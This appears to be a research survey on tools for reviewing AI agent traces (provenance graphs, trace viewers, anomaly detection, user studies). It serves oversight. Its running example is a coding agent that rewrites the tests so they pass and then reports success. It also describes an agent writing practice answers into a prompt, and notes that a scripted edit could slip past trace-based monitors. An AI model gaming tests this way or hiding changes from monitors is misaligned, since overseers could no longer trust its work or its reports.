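One object can be several entities. In W3C's example, someone drives a car from Boston to Cambridge, and "car in Boston" and "car in Cambridge" are separate entities. Similarly, each edit to a file creates a new version with its own place in the graph. This is what the last part of run A looks like, with "code" for the file that contains the faulty function:

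```
code v1  → [4 edit] → code v2  ─┐
                                ├→ [7 test] → "pass" → [8 report] → "success"
tests v1 → [6 edit] → tests v2 ─┘
```

The arrows follow the flow from cause to effect, whereas PROV's own relations point back towards the origin. A reader who starts at "success" and goes left soon reaches step 6 and sees that it changed the tests, which the event types hid. The graph also separates cases that the sequence of types could not:

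| Run | Code used by the last test run | Tests used by the last test run |
|---|---|---|
| Run A | v2 | v2 |
| Run B | v2 | v1 |
| Same order as A, but an honest second repair | v3 | v1 |
| Tampering in the first edit | v1 | v2 |

A legitimate change to the tests would also produce "tests v2", so the reader still has to open the edit and compare it with the task. PROV can help a little because it can link an activity to a plan, the steps someone intended. If the graph stored the user's instruction as a plan, a viewer could show "don't change the existing tests" next to step 6.

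Derivation takes more judgement than the other relations. In W3C's example, a painter mixes some paint but never puts it on the canvas. The painter used the paint while producing the picture, but the picture doesn't derive from it. Use and generation are therefore necessary for derivation but not sufficient, and PROV leaves it to others to decide when one thing influenced another. In run A, step 7 used the code, but if the agent had replaced the test with one that always passes, the result would not depend on the code.

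### Tracing backwards through a computer's records

Security investigators use provenance graphs to find out how an attacker got in. BackTracker, a program from 2003, builds them from the operating system's log of which processes started other processes and which files each process read or wrote. The investigator chooses a starting point, such as a suspicious file, and the program reads the log backward. Whenever an event could have affected something already in the graph, the program adds the event's source.

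Li, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Threat Detection and Investigation with System-level Provenance Graphs*, define the link between two events formally. If each event carries data or control from *u* to *v* at time *t*, the second event may depend on the first when:

v₁ = u₂ and t₁ < t₂

So the first event has to come before the second and end where the second begins. Suppose each edit and test in run A is a separate process, and the investigator starts from the file that holds the "pass" result. The program adds the second test process, which wrote the file. It then adds the code and the tests, which that process read, and finally the edits that produced them. It leaves out the first test process, which wrote none of these files.

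The condition on time also helps if the agent restored the original test file after the tests passed. BackTracker would ignore the restoration because it came too late to affect the result. It would still keep step 6, which the file's timestamps would no longer show.

BackTracker's developers tried it on a machine they had left open to attack. The log for one 24-hour period contained 155,344 objects (mainly processes and files) and about 1.2 million events. Tracing back from a modified login program left 5,281 objects and 9,825 events, still too many to read comfortably. Filters reduced these to 24 objects and 28 events, and the resulting graph showed that the attacker had come in through the web server. The filtered items included unchanged files and a history file that every new command shell reads. Some of the filters could have removed a necessary link in another attack.

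### Why the graph explodes

According to *HADES* (2024), most tracing cautiously treats every input to a process as a possible cause of everything the process later produces. When a process runs for a long time, the number of links grows rapidly and most of them are false, a problem called dependency explosion.

*High Accuracy Attack Provenance via Binary-based Execution Partition*, by Lee, Zhang and Xu, describes a user who visited 11 websites and received 14 emails in 29 minutes. One email had a link to a malicious page, which installed a program that gave attackers access to the computer. Tracing back from that program led to the Firefox browser, which had stayed open throughout and had 225 network connections, any of which could have been the source. The email program had read all 14 emails, so it couldn't be used to tell which one was responsible. The whole graph had 354 edges.

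Firefox handles several pages at once and saves files with a delay. It was active on 21 harmless connections between opening the malicious page and saving the file. The connection closest in time went to Google, so choosing it would have been wrong. An existing method that divides a program's work at each network read reduced the graph to 145 links, but also removed the path back to the email.

Graphs from larger investigations can have over a million links, according to *A Benign Activity Extraction Method for Malignant Activity Identification using Data Provenance* (2025). The paper cites a survey in which technical managers of security products wanted about 10 to 100 links.

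The same problem affects agents. The trace of run A above stayed small because it left out the program that runs the agent. That program started every tool and read every result, so including it would connect the final report to everything before it. The model has the same effect, because each prompt normally contains the whole conversation so far. If every step could depend on all earlier ones, run A would have 28 possible links between steps, and the 554 tool calls made by the agent that wrote a machine-learning paper would have 153,181.

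### Remedies and their costs

Li and colleagues compare the main ways of recording more precise links:

| Method | Overhead | Accuracy | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system records alone | Low | Low | Nothing extra |
| Execution partitioning | Low | Medium | Changes to the programs |
| Causality inference | Medium | Medium | Training, or running a program twice |
| Taint analysis | High | High | A framework that follows data inside a program |

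Taint analysis marks a piece of input and follows it through the program to identify which outputs it reached. Li and colleagues report an overhead of two to ten times for such fine-grained recording.

Execution partitioning divides a long-lived process into smaller units. Lee and colleagues treat each pass through a program's main loop as a unit, because it usually handles one request, email or page. All 94 long-running Linux programs they examined had such loops. They also record when one unit passes work to another, such as when a page triggers a file save. In the example, this reduced the graph from 354 links to 23 and still led to the right email. The method slowed programs by less than 1.4%, but it needs training runs to find the loops and then modifies each program.

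*MPI* avoids the training by annotating a program's high-level tasks, and has lower overhead. *HADES* instead divides activity by login session, which also reduces false links between machines.

Other tools leave the recording unchanged, assign each link a weight, and hide the links that look irrelevant. *ProGQL* (2025) notes that these techniques don't work for every attack.

Partitioning probably helps less with agents than with browsers. A turn of the agent's loop is an obvious unit, but each turn depends on earlier ones because the model rereads what came before. Taint analysis could follow a file into the prompt, but every token the model then writes could depend on that file. So agent tools mostly search the text of the trace for evidence of particular links.

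### Where the links in an agent's graph come from

Three prototypes from 2026 build graphs of agents' work, and they differ in where they get their evidence.

Wu, Castelo and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTTRAILS*, work from an ordinary log after the run. Their tool treats tool calls as activities and their inputs and outputs as entities. It collects identifying strings from each output, such as a filename, a web address or a storage number. If a later call mentions one of these strings in its arguments, the tool draws a link:

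K(eⱼ) ∩ refs(cᵢ) ≠ ∅, with j < i

Here K(eⱼ) is the set of strings that identify output *j*, and refs(cᵢ) is the set of things mentioned in call *i*. Weaker evidence, such as a shared search term or column name, produces only a candidate link. A language model then proposes changes to the draft graph, and the program rejects any that violate chronological order or refer to something that doesn't exist. AgentTrails keeps the exact matches, the candidates and the model's changes distinct, so a reader can decide how much to trust each one.

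LEDGER (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) runs alongside a coding agent and lets a reader trace the agent's claims back to the transcript. Its lowest layer is a copy of the transcript, which a program divides into records by fixed rules. A language model groups these records into pieces of work and then into phases, such as inspecting or validating. The model also adds links with names like "uses", "produces", "checked by" and "supports". A reader can start from a claim in the final report, follow the "supports" links to a test or a table, and open the original record.

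*Graph of Trace* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) relies more on the agent itself. It instructs a scientific agent to report each subtask as soon as it finishes. A second model, the monitor, turns the report into a node and chooses which earlier nodes it depends on. A program checks that those nodes exist and that the links don't form a loop, then adds the new node to a graph that the user can watch during the run. This process only adds to the record, so it can't be used to alter earlier entries. But the checks cover only the form of the graph, so a false link can pass them.

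Run A shows how much of a useful graph may be inference, if the trace contains only tool calls and their results:

| Link | Evidence in the trace |
|---|---|
| Step 6 generated tests v2 | Recorded, because the edit names the file |
| Step 7 used tests v2 | Inferred, because the command says only "run the tests" |
| "Success" was derived from "pass" | Inferred from the wording of the report |

An exact match on filenames would miss the middle link, which connects the tampering to the result. A language model would probably add it, since it can guess which files a test command uses. But LEDGER's graph could then show that the passing tests check step 6 and support the report. That would look like good evidence, even though step 6 had changed what the tests check.

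Kim and colleagues suggest that future versions should visually separate recorded structure from inferred structure and emphasise unsupported claims. One simple way to separate the two would be to draw recorded links as solid arrows and inferred links as dashed ones.

### Joining several runs

AgentTrails can also combine the graphs of several runs. It describes each tool call by its tool, its inputs and outputs, its neighbours in the graph and the sources it goes back to. It then scores the similarity of two calls as a weighted sum:

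S = Σ wₘsₘ

Each *s* compares one of these features on a scale from 0 to 1, and the weights *w* add up to 1. The program clusters similar calls, draws each cluster as one node, and makes nodes and links larger when more runs share them.

In our 100 runs, the edit to the test file could become a separate branch with a support of 2. But that edit uses the same tool as a legitimate one, so with other weights the program might merge the two and hide the difference. Wu and colleagues say the weights still need principled tuning. Users can also fade or remove branches with little support, which would hide run A, as a frequency filter does in a flow diagram.

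### How often the links are right

Only Gao and colleagues report accuracy figures. Five experts in AI, neuroscience and biology used an agent to reproduce research in seven cases and then checked the graphs. They judged 101 of 103 nodes and 120 of 125 links (96%) to be correct. The figure for links doesn't account for any that the monitor should have drawn but didn't.

One problem was that the monitor sometimes failed to link an experiment to the setup it needed, or a final report to all the experiments it summarised. After a long run, it could also attach a new line of work to the end of the previous one, which made independent experiments look sequential. A reader who followed the links back from a conclusion could therefore miss some of the work behind it.

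The experts rated usability at 4.29 out of 5 with the graph and 2.51 when they had only the dialogue, logs and code. These ratings are opinions from a few people who had used the graph, and nobody measured whether they found more mistakes with it. The graphs were small, from five nodes to just over twenty, and Gao and colleagues say the display isn't ready for hundreds of nodes.

For AgentTrails, Wu and colleagues marked 234 correct links by hand in ten traces, but they call the results only "promising" and give no accuracy figure. They demonstrate the tool on two examples, with no outside users taking part. In a physics task, the graph showed how several quantities fed into one constant, which the agent then used in two more calculations. In a comparison of three genetics runs, the best-scoring run followed a direct path, while the others made extra calls that led away from it.

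Kim and colleagues likewise describe two case studies without an accuracy figure or a user study. One is similar to run A. An agent added a function to NetworkX, a Python library for working with graphs, and its tests passed. It then checked how similar functions handle missing nodes, added a safeguard and wrote another test. The final message mentioned one passing test run, but the graph showed which test covered which behaviour. This is a good use of a claim-to-evidence graph, though the agent had done nothing wrong and the researchers knew what to look for. They acknowledge that the model's groups and links can be incomplete, unstable or wrong, and suggest building the graph repeatedly to see whether it changes.

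### When a change bypasses the tools

All three tools depend on what the trace records. Suppose that at step 6 of run A, the agent rewrites the test file with a script instead of its editing tool. The trace will contain the command but may not name the file. If it doesn't, the graph will have no "tests v2" node, and the reader won't be able to tell from the graph that one is missing. The final test run will appear to use the original tests, as in run B.

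LEDGER can have this problem because it takes file names from commands and their output. Kim and colleagues also warn that the hooks, which notify LEDGER when the agent uses a tool, may not catch every kind of tool call. LEDGER keeps the full transcript as a backup and marks records it doesn't recognise, but this can't recover a change that the transcript never described. In Graph of Trace, an agent could leave step 6 out of its reports, or describe it as "fixed the failing test".

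Operating-system records would still show that the script wrote the file. But they don't cover changes on unmonitored machines, and an attacker with enough control over the operating system can make them unreliable.

A simpler safeguard would be to store a fingerprint of each important file before every test run. If the test file's fingerprint changed between steps 5 and 7 and no recorded step had changed the file, the viewer could draw "tests v2" with no arrow leading into it. The diagram would then show that the passing result came from different tests, though not how the change happened. AgentStepper's view of code changes could then help show what changed.

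## Do research debugging tools help developers understand an agent's run?

AgentStepper, which Hutter and Pradel built for debugging software-development agents, saves a new version of the agent's working folder after every tool call. It can therefore show that a test file changed even if the agent rewrote it with a script. Users see these versions as a commit history, a list of changes like the one in version-control software. Clicking an entry shows the lines the agent added and removed.

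The main panel shows the run as two conversations in parallel columns, one between the agent's program and the model, and the other between the program and its tools. Each message appears as a one-sentence summary. A language model writes the summary by comparing the message with the previous one, so that it can leave out text that every prompt repeats. Developers can open the full message with one click.

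Developers can also use AgentStepper to pause a run before and after each model call and tool call, as they would with breakpoints in an ordinary debugger. They can edit the prompt, the response, the tool call or its output before the run continues. Connecting AgentStepper to three existing agents required changing 39 to 42 lines of code in each.

For run A, the commit history would contain an entry for step 6 that links to the changed test. A summary such as "changes the expected result so that the test passes" would reveal the tampering, but a hurried reader might not click an entry that said only "updates the tests".

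### Answering questions and finding bugs

Hutter and Pradel tested AgentStepper with twelve computer science students and PhD candidates. Six used AgentStepper, and the other six read the agents' console output and log files in a code editor.

In the comprehension task, participants studied a run in which SWE-Agent got stuck repeating the same change while adding a feature to a personal finance program. They had 25 minutes to answer 14 questions, such as which Python packages the agent had installed. In each of the two bug tasks, they had 12 minutes to work out why an agent had failed. In both cases, a bug in the program that runs the agent caused the failure, rather than bad model output.

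| Measure | Raw logs | AgentStepper |
|---|---|---|
| Median comprehension score | 64% | 67% |
| Bugs found | 2 of 12 attempts (17%) | 6 of 10 attempts (60%) |
| Average frustration, out of 7 | 5.4 | 2.4 |

AgentStepper's group has only ten attempts at the bug tasks because Hutter and Pradel excluded one participant who already knew both agents.

The comprehension gain of 3 percentage points is negligible, since each of the 14 questions was worth about 7 points. Scores also varied widely within each group, and people who knew more about such agents tended to do better with or without AgentStepper.

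The gain was larger on the bug tasks, perhaps because AgentStepper gave its users evidence that was very hard to get from the logs. In one task, RepairAgent's editing tool had reported success, but the change never reached the code. The log contained the success message, while AgentStepper's record of code changes showed that nothing had changed. A plain list of changed files after each step might have helped the group using logs just as much.

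On each bug task, one of six people found the bug with logs and three of five found it with AgentStepper. Hutter and Pradel call the advantage across the bug tasks statistically significant, but Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.24 for each task. Combining the tasks lowers the p-value but counts every participant twice.

The workload ratings also need some caution, because a tool can make people feel more successful without making them much more accurate. On the comprehension task, AgentStepper's users rated their own performance significantly better than the other group rated theirs, although the two groups' scores were almost the same.

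### Looking up facts

AgentGUI is a program for people who run several agents for long periods. Its activity feed displays reasoning, written output, tool calls and results differently so that readers can skim them. A separate timeline of the run shows how long the agent spent on each activity. Users can also interrupt and redirect an agent.

Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) compared AgentGUI with Hermes Dashboard, an existing viewer for the same agent. Eight people each read one run in AgentGUI and another in the dashboard, and answered 14 or 15 questions about each. With AgentGUI, they averaged 90 seconds per question instead of 145 and got 93% right instead of 80%. The dashboard's average would have been about 84% without one person's session, in which they scored only 50%.

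Zhao and colleagues tested these differences with a sign-flip test. If the choice of viewer made no difference, each person's change in time could equally well have been positive or negative, which gives 2⁸ = 256 equally likely combinations for eight people. The p-value is the share of combinations whose average is at least as far from zero as the real one:

- For all questions together, the p-value for time was 0.023, or 6/256.
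- For questions about how the agent spent its time, it was 0.008, or 2/256. This is the lowest value the test can give with eight people, and it means that all eight were faster with AgentGUI.

AgentGUI helped most consistently with questions about time, probably because its overview shows durations as lengths. With the dashboard, readers have to subtract message times to find a duration, just as readers had to subtract dates in the table that Alonso and colleagues compared with LifeLines.

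These are lookup questions, which measure how quickly and accurately someone can find a specified fact. The questionnaire also included hints about where to look in each viewer, which reduced the effect of unfamiliarity with the viewers but removed part of the search a reviewer would normally do. For run A, a question like "How long did the second test run take?" would be easy to answer with AgentGUI's overview, but a reader could answer it correctly without noticing the tampering.

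In one run in the study, the agent had to improve a prompt for answering medical questions. It broke its instructions by writing the answers to the practice questions into the prompt, which then scored 100% on those questions and 42% on the test. Zhao and colleagues could have used this run to test whether people notice problems on their own, by asking whether anything was wrong before asking about details, but they don't report doing so.

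Jyu and colleagues found an even larger gain when people searched for runs with particular features. Five participants used Graphectory Viewer and a command-line viewer on sets of 25 runs. They had ten minutes to find, for example, a run with a command repeated at least 20 times or a thought longer than 700 characters. They answered correctly in 2 of 25 attempts with the command-line viewer and 21 of 25 with Graphectory Viewer.

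Graphectory Viewer scales its arrowheads by the length of a thought, so its picture already showed the answer to one of the tasks, which a short script could also have found. Every participant used the command-line viewer first, so they had practised the tasks before they tried Graphectory Viewer. Jyu and colleagues acknowledge the fixed order and that the tasks may have favoured visual search.

### Forking a run

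*From Watching to Steering*, by Yan and colleagues, presents VibeTrace, a tool that draws a coding agent's actions as a branching flow of icons. Larger icons stand for longer actions, opacity shows how many tokens an action used, and failed actions are red. Clicking an icon opens the matching part of the conversation.

VibeTrace also lets users fork a run from any earlier action. It keeps the work up to that point, and the agent continues from there with new instructions. The original continuation stays on screen as a greyed-out branch, so users can compare it with the new one.

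In one example, a user asked for a web application that suggests meals and disliked the visual style the agent chose. He forked the run just before the agent started building and told it to agree on the design with him first. The agent then asked him several questions about style, and he preferred the new version. The trace helped him find a good place to fork, but he had noticed the problem by looking at the finished application.

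As with AGDebugger, a developer could use a fork to correct run A, but only after finding out what happened at step 6.

Yan and colleagues tested VibeTrace's display without its forking feature by giving 20 people ten multiple-choice questions about parts of real coding sessions. The questions were about what the agent had done, where an error was, or what had caused it. Each person answered five using the display and five using the terminal output of OpenCode, the agent VibeTrace is built on.

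| Measure | Terminal output | VibeTrace |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 76% | 95% |
| Average time per question | 99.7 s | 44.0 s |

On average, people answered almost one more question in five correctly, in less than half the time. Both differences were statistically significant, which is reasonable evidence that the drawing helps with questions like these. However, people who are asked where an error occurred already know that there is one, and the answer choices narrow their search. Red icons help only if the software recorded a failure, which it would not have done for step 6 of run A.

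Finding a red icon may not be enough to explain the failure either. Another VibeTrace user saw three red icons in a run that had failed to produce a web page. He read the details of each and then opened the final step, where he learned the cause from a written summary. The agent didn't have the tool it needed to save files.

Eight other people used VibeTrace for complete tasks and gave it a high score on the System Usability Scale, 85.9 out of 100. Nobody did the same tasks without forking, so the study doesn't show whether forking led to better results than restarting or sending another message.

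VibeTrace can also turn users' corrections into reusable instructions for the agent. When Yan and colleagues tested this on a benchmark, the share of solved tasks rose from 65% to 68%. But a program supplied the corrections and used the benchmark's own verdicts to decide when to fork, so the result is not evidence that people can recognise when a run has gone wrong.

### Annotating a run

Other tools let people add their own judgements to a run. *Agent Trajectory Explorer* (Desmond, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes an IBM tool that divides a run into turns, each with a thought, an action and an observation. Users can mark any thought or action as good or bad. A reviewer could mark step 6 of run A as bad, but the next reader wouldn't know why from the mark alone. Desmond and colleagues planned to add comments. They report no user study.

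*TraceView* (Sajadi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) lets users label how the parts of a run relate to each other, with twelve labels to choose from. For example, if an agent uses a test failure to plan a repair, the link from the test result to the agent's next thought is "informative". If the agent draws the wrong conclusion from the result, the link is a "misinterpretation". TraceView then draws the run as a graph, which users can filter to see, say, only repetitions or contradictions.

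Labelling takes a lot of work. TraceView links each thought to its action, and links each step to the next in four ways, so a run with *n* complete steps has this many links:

n + 4(n − 1) = 5n − 4

Run A would need 36 labels, and a run of 40 steps would need 196. Bouzenia and Pradel labelled about 14,000 such links in 120 runs by hand, and their first round took months.

Building the graph makes a reviewer read each result next to the agent's response to it. In run A, the reviewer would see "tests fail" beside the edit to the test file. But anyone who labels that link correctly has already found the tampering, so the finished graph would mainly help later readers.

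Five researchers tried TraceView and filled in a survey. They gave it a median rating of 5 out of 5 for being more efficient than raw logs, but they did no timed tasks with either. When rating whether they could interpret the graph without guessing, they gave scores ranging from 1 to 5. Participants complained that node labels such as "T0" and "A0" were uninformative and asked for short summaries. Sajadi and colleagues wanted early feedback on the design, and they plan a larger study.

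### Finding problems nobody asked about

Reviewers often don't know what to ask. For *Atlas*, Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 researchers and engineers who use agents for research. One found out by accident that the agent had limited an experiment to 20 samples instead of 2,000. For another, one incorrect condition in the code invalidated an entire experiment, which they noticed only because the result looked suspicious to an expert.

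Their tool, Atlas, is for people who return to a run after hours or days away. It draws a tree that starts from the research goal and has a node for each of the agent's turns. Branches show the directions the agent pursued, postponed or ruled out, and the agent's reasons. This could help a reader notice that the agent abandoned a promising idea, which is easy to miss in a long transcript. But the sample limit and the incorrect condition were not choices between research directions, so a reader would probably have to open the code to find them.

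Fourteen researchers reviewed one run with Atlas and another with an ordinary workspace that combined a chat with the agent's files. They had the full transcript both times. They reported that Atlas made the agent's decisions clearer and the work less demanding. These ratings reflect how well people thought they understood a run, and the AgentStepper trial shows that such ratings can improve even when scores barely do.

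A simple timeline can reveal some problems that produce no error message. *Agent ATO* (2026) presents one that draws each of a coding agent's interactions as a small rectangle and can filter them to show only reading, writing or execution steps. In a case study of repeated runs, one attempt alternated between editing and testing, while another made edits without running the matching tests. The timeline makes such a gap visible, but run A has no such gap because it tested after each edit.

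### What else could explain the gains

| Tool | People | Baseline | Task | Correct answers, baseline to tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentStepper | 12 | Raw logs | Answer questions | 64% to 67% |
| AgentStepper | 11 | Raw logs | Find bugs in the agent's program | 17% to 60% |
| AgentGUI | 8 | Dashboard with the same kinds of information | Look up facts | 80% to 93% |
| Graphectory Viewer | 5 | Command-line viewer | Find runs with a given feature | 8% to 84% |
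| VibeTrace | 20 | Terminal output | Multiple-choice questions | 76% to 95% |

The tasks and baselines were too different to rank the tools by these percentages. AgentGUI was compared with the strongest baseline, a graphical viewer that showed the same five kinds of information. Raw logs and terminal output are fair baselines if developers would otherwise use them, but beating them doesn't show that a tool is better than a well-designed list with a search box.

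In all these trials, the tool's builders also ran the test. This is normal for a prototype, and the AgentGUI and VibeTrace teams did balance which runs or questions people saw in each format. But builders tend to choose tasks that suit their tool's features, even if they mean to be fair. The samples were also small, and many participants were students or researchers who had not built the agents they were reviewing.

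Most of the tools combine visualization with other features. AgentStepper adds summaries and a record of code changes, and VibeTrace's full interface adds editing. Wang and colleagues combined XAgen's flowchart with automatic scores and a way to give feedback. If people do better with such a tool, it is unclear how much the visualization contributed.

Joshi (2026), in *XAI for Coding Agent Failures*, gives some idea of how much text alone can do. Twenty people tried to identify the causes of failed runs under three conditions:

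| Material | Correct causes, technical participants | Correct causes, non-technical participants |
|---|---|---|
| Raw trace | 42% | 18% |
| Raw trace and a chatbot's explanation | 68% | 52% |
| Diagram, structured explanation and recommendations | 89% | 76% |

In both groups, more than half of the total gain appeared in the condition with the chatbot's explanation and no diagram. The rest could be due to the diagram, the better explanation or the recommendations. Most participants praised the diagram, but the study didn't isolate its effect. The results also deserve caution because the paper's table lists one planning failure among 32 failed runs, while its discussion gives the share of planning failures as 43.8%.

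A better test would use four versions of the same viewer: a list with the full text, a list with summaries, a drawing with the full text, and a drawing with summaries. All four would need the same events, search functions and access to changed files, and none would allow editing. The effect of the drawing would then be:

effect = ½[(D₁ − L₁) + (D₂ − L₂)]

D is the share of faulty runs in which readers found the fault using the drawing, and L is the share in which they found it using the list. Subscript 1 marks the versions with full text, and subscript 2 marks those with summaries. Comparing D₁ − L₁ with D₂ − L₂ would also show whether a drawing still helps once readers have good summaries.

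A study of whether readers can discover faults would give them the agent's instructions and trace, with no hint about whether the run was faulty. Someone outside the development team would choose the runs and record both the faults readers found and their false alarms. The set could include run A, along with a run that has a legitimate second repair and a run in which the agent tampered with the tests in its first edit. Readers who flagged every repeated edit would get two of these three wrong.

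Such a trial would need far more people than any of the prototype studies had. If each person read one faulty run, and the drawing raised the share who found the fault from 40% to 60%, the trial would need about 97 people using the list and 97 using the drawing to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level.

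## How well do people find anomalies in event-sequence displays?

Psychologists have studied a simpler version of this problem for decades by asking people to find one item among many on a screen. In *A Feature-Integration Theory of Attention*, Treisman and Gelade (1980) found that people spotted a target with a unique colour about as quickly among many items as among few. When only a combination of features made the target unique, such as a green T among green Xs and brown Ts, each extra item added to the search time.

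The increase was about twice as steep when there was no target, as we would expect if people check items one at a time. On average they find a target halfway through, but they have to check every item to be sure there is none. Later research found no sharp line between the two kinds of search, since people can use colour to narrow down where they look.

### What colour can do for a run

Guo and colleagues' survey describes several anomaly displays that draw each event as a rectangle coloured by type. Drawing the 100 runs this way, with one row per run, would produce 604 rectangles. If edits to test files had their own colour, the two in this set would probably stand out at once. But if the task allowed some test changes, and 30 other runs had legitimate ones, that colour would appear in 32 rows and the reader would need to check each of them.

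A pattern such as "an edit after a failed test" is more like the green T. Edits and failed tests could both be common, so neither colour alone would reveal the pattern, and the reader would have to check neighbouring events row by row. A program could find the pattern and give it its own colour, but only if somebody had thought to look for it.

### When targets are rare

Laboratory searches often include a target in half the trials, but in real reviews targets can be much rarer. For *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools among other objects and varied how often a tool appeared:

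| Pictures with a target | Targets missed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 7% |
| 10% | 16% |
| 1% | 30% |

When targets were rare, people gave up sooner.

Experts can also miss more targets when targets are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half had cancer, they missed 12%. The setting also differed, so rarity may not explain the whole difference.

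An earlier experiment with 14 readers of chest images found no significant effect when the share of abnormal images varied between 2% and 28% (Gur, Rockette and colleagues, *Prevalence Effect in a Laboratory Environment*, 2003). The experiment's measure, AUROC, may explain this because it depends only on how readers rank the images. If readers kept the same ranking but became more reluctant to report anything, they would miss more abnormalities and the AUROC would stay the same.

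Runs like A make up 2% of our set, which is rare enough for this effect to matter. The exact percentages may not carry over to agent runs, because reading a run takes much longer than looking at a picture and depends more on reasoning. But the effect is a reason to distrust trials in which every run is faulty. Participants in the AgentStepper study knew that each agent had failed, so they had no reason to stop early and conclude that nothing was wrong.

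### How EventThread3 marks unlikely events

If people miss rare events, a program could look for them first. Guo, Gotz and colleagues (2019), in *Visual Anomaly Detection in Event Sequence Data*, present EventThread3, which marks suspicious events and shows them next to similar normal sequences. It needs no examples of known anomalies but assumes that most sequences are normal. It works in five steps:

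1. It divides each sequence into time slots and records which event types occur in each slot.
2. A variational autoencoder, a kind of neural network, compresses each sequence into 16 numbers and then tries to rebuild it from them. The network first estimates a range for each number and then draws a value from that range at random. So few numbers can't hold every peculiarity, so the rebuilt sequence tends towards what is common in the data.
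3. The program compares the 16 numbers for each sequence with those of the other sequences. A sequence counts as anomalous if it lies in a sparser region than its neighbours do.
4. The rebuilt sequence gives every event type a probability, *p*, in every slot. An event that occurred gets the anomaly score 1 − *p*, and one that didn't occur gets the score *p*.
5. The program marks events in the anomalous sequence that score above a threshold, which is 0.6 unless the user changes it. It calls them "redundant" if they occurred and "missing" if they didn't.

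Suppose each step of run A has its own slot, and slot 6 contains an edit but no report. If the model gives an edit in that slot a probability of 0.1 and a report a probability of 0.85, the edit scores 0.9 and the missing report scores 0.85, so the program marks both.

The network learns by reducing a loss with two parts:

L = Lᵣ + w·Lₖₗ

Lᵣ measures how badly the probabilities match the original events. Lₖₗ keeps the compressed sequences close to a standard normal distribution, and *w* sets the strength of that term. Lᵣ weights each error in rebuilding an event by 1/log *n*, where *n* is the number of times that event type occurs, so that common events don't dominate. An error on an event type that occurs twice therefore gets 6.6 times the weight of an error on one that occurs 100 times. This weighting could make rare events harder to spot as anomalies, because a model that learns to rebuild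 a rare event will give it a higher probability and a lower anomaly score.

To help users check the marks, EventThread3 aligns the anomalous sequence with similar normal ones and calculates a support rate for each mark. This is the share of those normal sequences that lack the event in that slot if it was marked redundant, or have it if it was marked missing. In the circles between the anomalous sequence and the normal ones, size shows the anomaly score, colour shows the type of anomaly, and stronger colour means more support.

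### Matching events instead of trusting probabilities

The probabilities have a weakness near the start of a sequence, where the model has little context and gives every event a low value. Ordinary first steps can therefore look redundant. Guo, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Anomaly Detection in Event Sequences via Sequence Matching and Visual Comparison*, describe a successor that also matches the events of the anomalous sequence with those of each similar normal one. Only events of the same type can match, and the program chooses the matches with the lowest total cost:

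| Situation | Cost |
|---|---|
| Event occurs only in the anomalous sequence | 1 − *p* |
| Event occurs only in the normal sequence | *p* |
| Event occurs in both | The difference between its two probabilities, plus the time gap |

An event that appears in both sequences at the same time adds nothing to the measured difference between them, however low its probability. The program can also detect a third kind of anomaly, an event at the wrong time. It marks the three kinds with a delete sign, an insert sign and an arrow to the expected slot.

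This is how it would mark four runs compared with run B, if it first classed them as anomalous:

| Run | Marks |
|---|---|
| Run A | Second edit and second test redundant, report late |
| Same order as A, but an honest second repair | The same |
| Tampering in the first edit | None |
| No test run (R S R E P) | Test missing, report early |

In run A, the time gap breaks the tie that global alignment left. Matching the first edits adds no penalty because both are in slot 4, so the delete sign goes on the second edit, the one that changed the tests. The last row shows the method's main advantage over colour, which is that it can mark a missing test even though there is no rectangle to colour.

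The third row shows the usual limit of relying on event types, because the program would never select that run for review. The program could also miss tampering that many agents did in the same way, because those runs would form a dense group of their own.

### The algorithm's accuracy

Both systems were tested on the same dataset, which contains sequences of operating-system calls labelled as coming from a normal or a hacked computer. The autoencoder was compared with two older methods, one based on the most similar sequences and one based on a hidden Markov model. It had higher precision overall, so a larger share of the sequences it flagged came from a hacked computer. It also detected more of the hacked sequences at false-positive rates below 25%.

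These results concern only the choice of sequences. Guo and colleagues did not test whether the program marked the right events within those sequences, and left that comparison to future work. The test also did not involve the display, so the curves don't measure how well people used it.

### What the doctors found

Four cardiologists used EventThread3 on the records of 10,183 heart patients, of whom the program classed 404 as anomalous. They picked one patient with a high score and compared him with 105 similar patients. They noticed a laboratory result that suggested a heart attack, but no drugs that directly treat one. They also noticed a sedative that one cardiologist associated mainly with seizures in newborns and children, although the patient was 69.

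The laboratory result had a support rate of 100% but an anomaly score of 0.59, so the program would not have marked it at the default threshold of 0.6.

For the 2021 version, a cardiologist and a kidney specialist spent about an hour and a half with the records of 7,537 patients, 176 of whom the program had classed as anomalous. When they compared one of these patients with a small group who had received similar kidney treatment, the program marked three events:

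| Mark | The doctors' judgement |
|---|---|
| Missing insulin | Abnormal |
| Regular use of fentanyl, a strong painkiller | Rare, unless the patient had needed several rescues |
| Use of octreotide | Not abnormal, possibly a treatment for liver disease |

The doctors clearly confirmed one of the three marks. They could reject the octreotide mark because they knew what the drug was for, and a reviewer of agent runs would need similar knowledge to tell a legitimate second repair from tampering. The program marks anomalies by rarity, and the cardiologist suggested combining this with medical criteria such as breaches of treatment guidelines.

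Both doctors called the system useful and easy to use. But the sessions had no answer key and no other display for comparison, so they measured the doctors' opinions, not how many anomalies the doctors found or missed.

### From a marked event to a found one

Even an accurate program produces many false alarms when faults are rare. The share of marked runs that are really faulty is:

precision = hr / (hr + f(1 − r))

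Here *r* is the share of runs that are faulty, *h* is the share of faulty runs the program marks, and *f* is the share of sound runs it marks. Suppose the program marks 90% of runs like A and 5% of the others. In 100 runs, it would mark about 1.8 faulty runs and 4.9 sound ones on average, so its precision would be 27%. If *f* were 25%, precision would fall to 7%.

Someone who has dismissed a dozen false alarms may dismiss the next mark too quickly. The opposite danger is that readers stop looking at whatever the program leaves unmarked. The share of faults they find is:

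found = ma + (1 − m)u

In this formula, *m* is the share of faults the program marks, *a* is the share of marked faults that readers accept as real, and *u* is the share of unmarked faults they find anyway. Imagine readers who find 50% of faults without any marks. With marks, they rely on the program and find only 20% of what it misses:

| Faults marked | Marked faults accepted | Total found |
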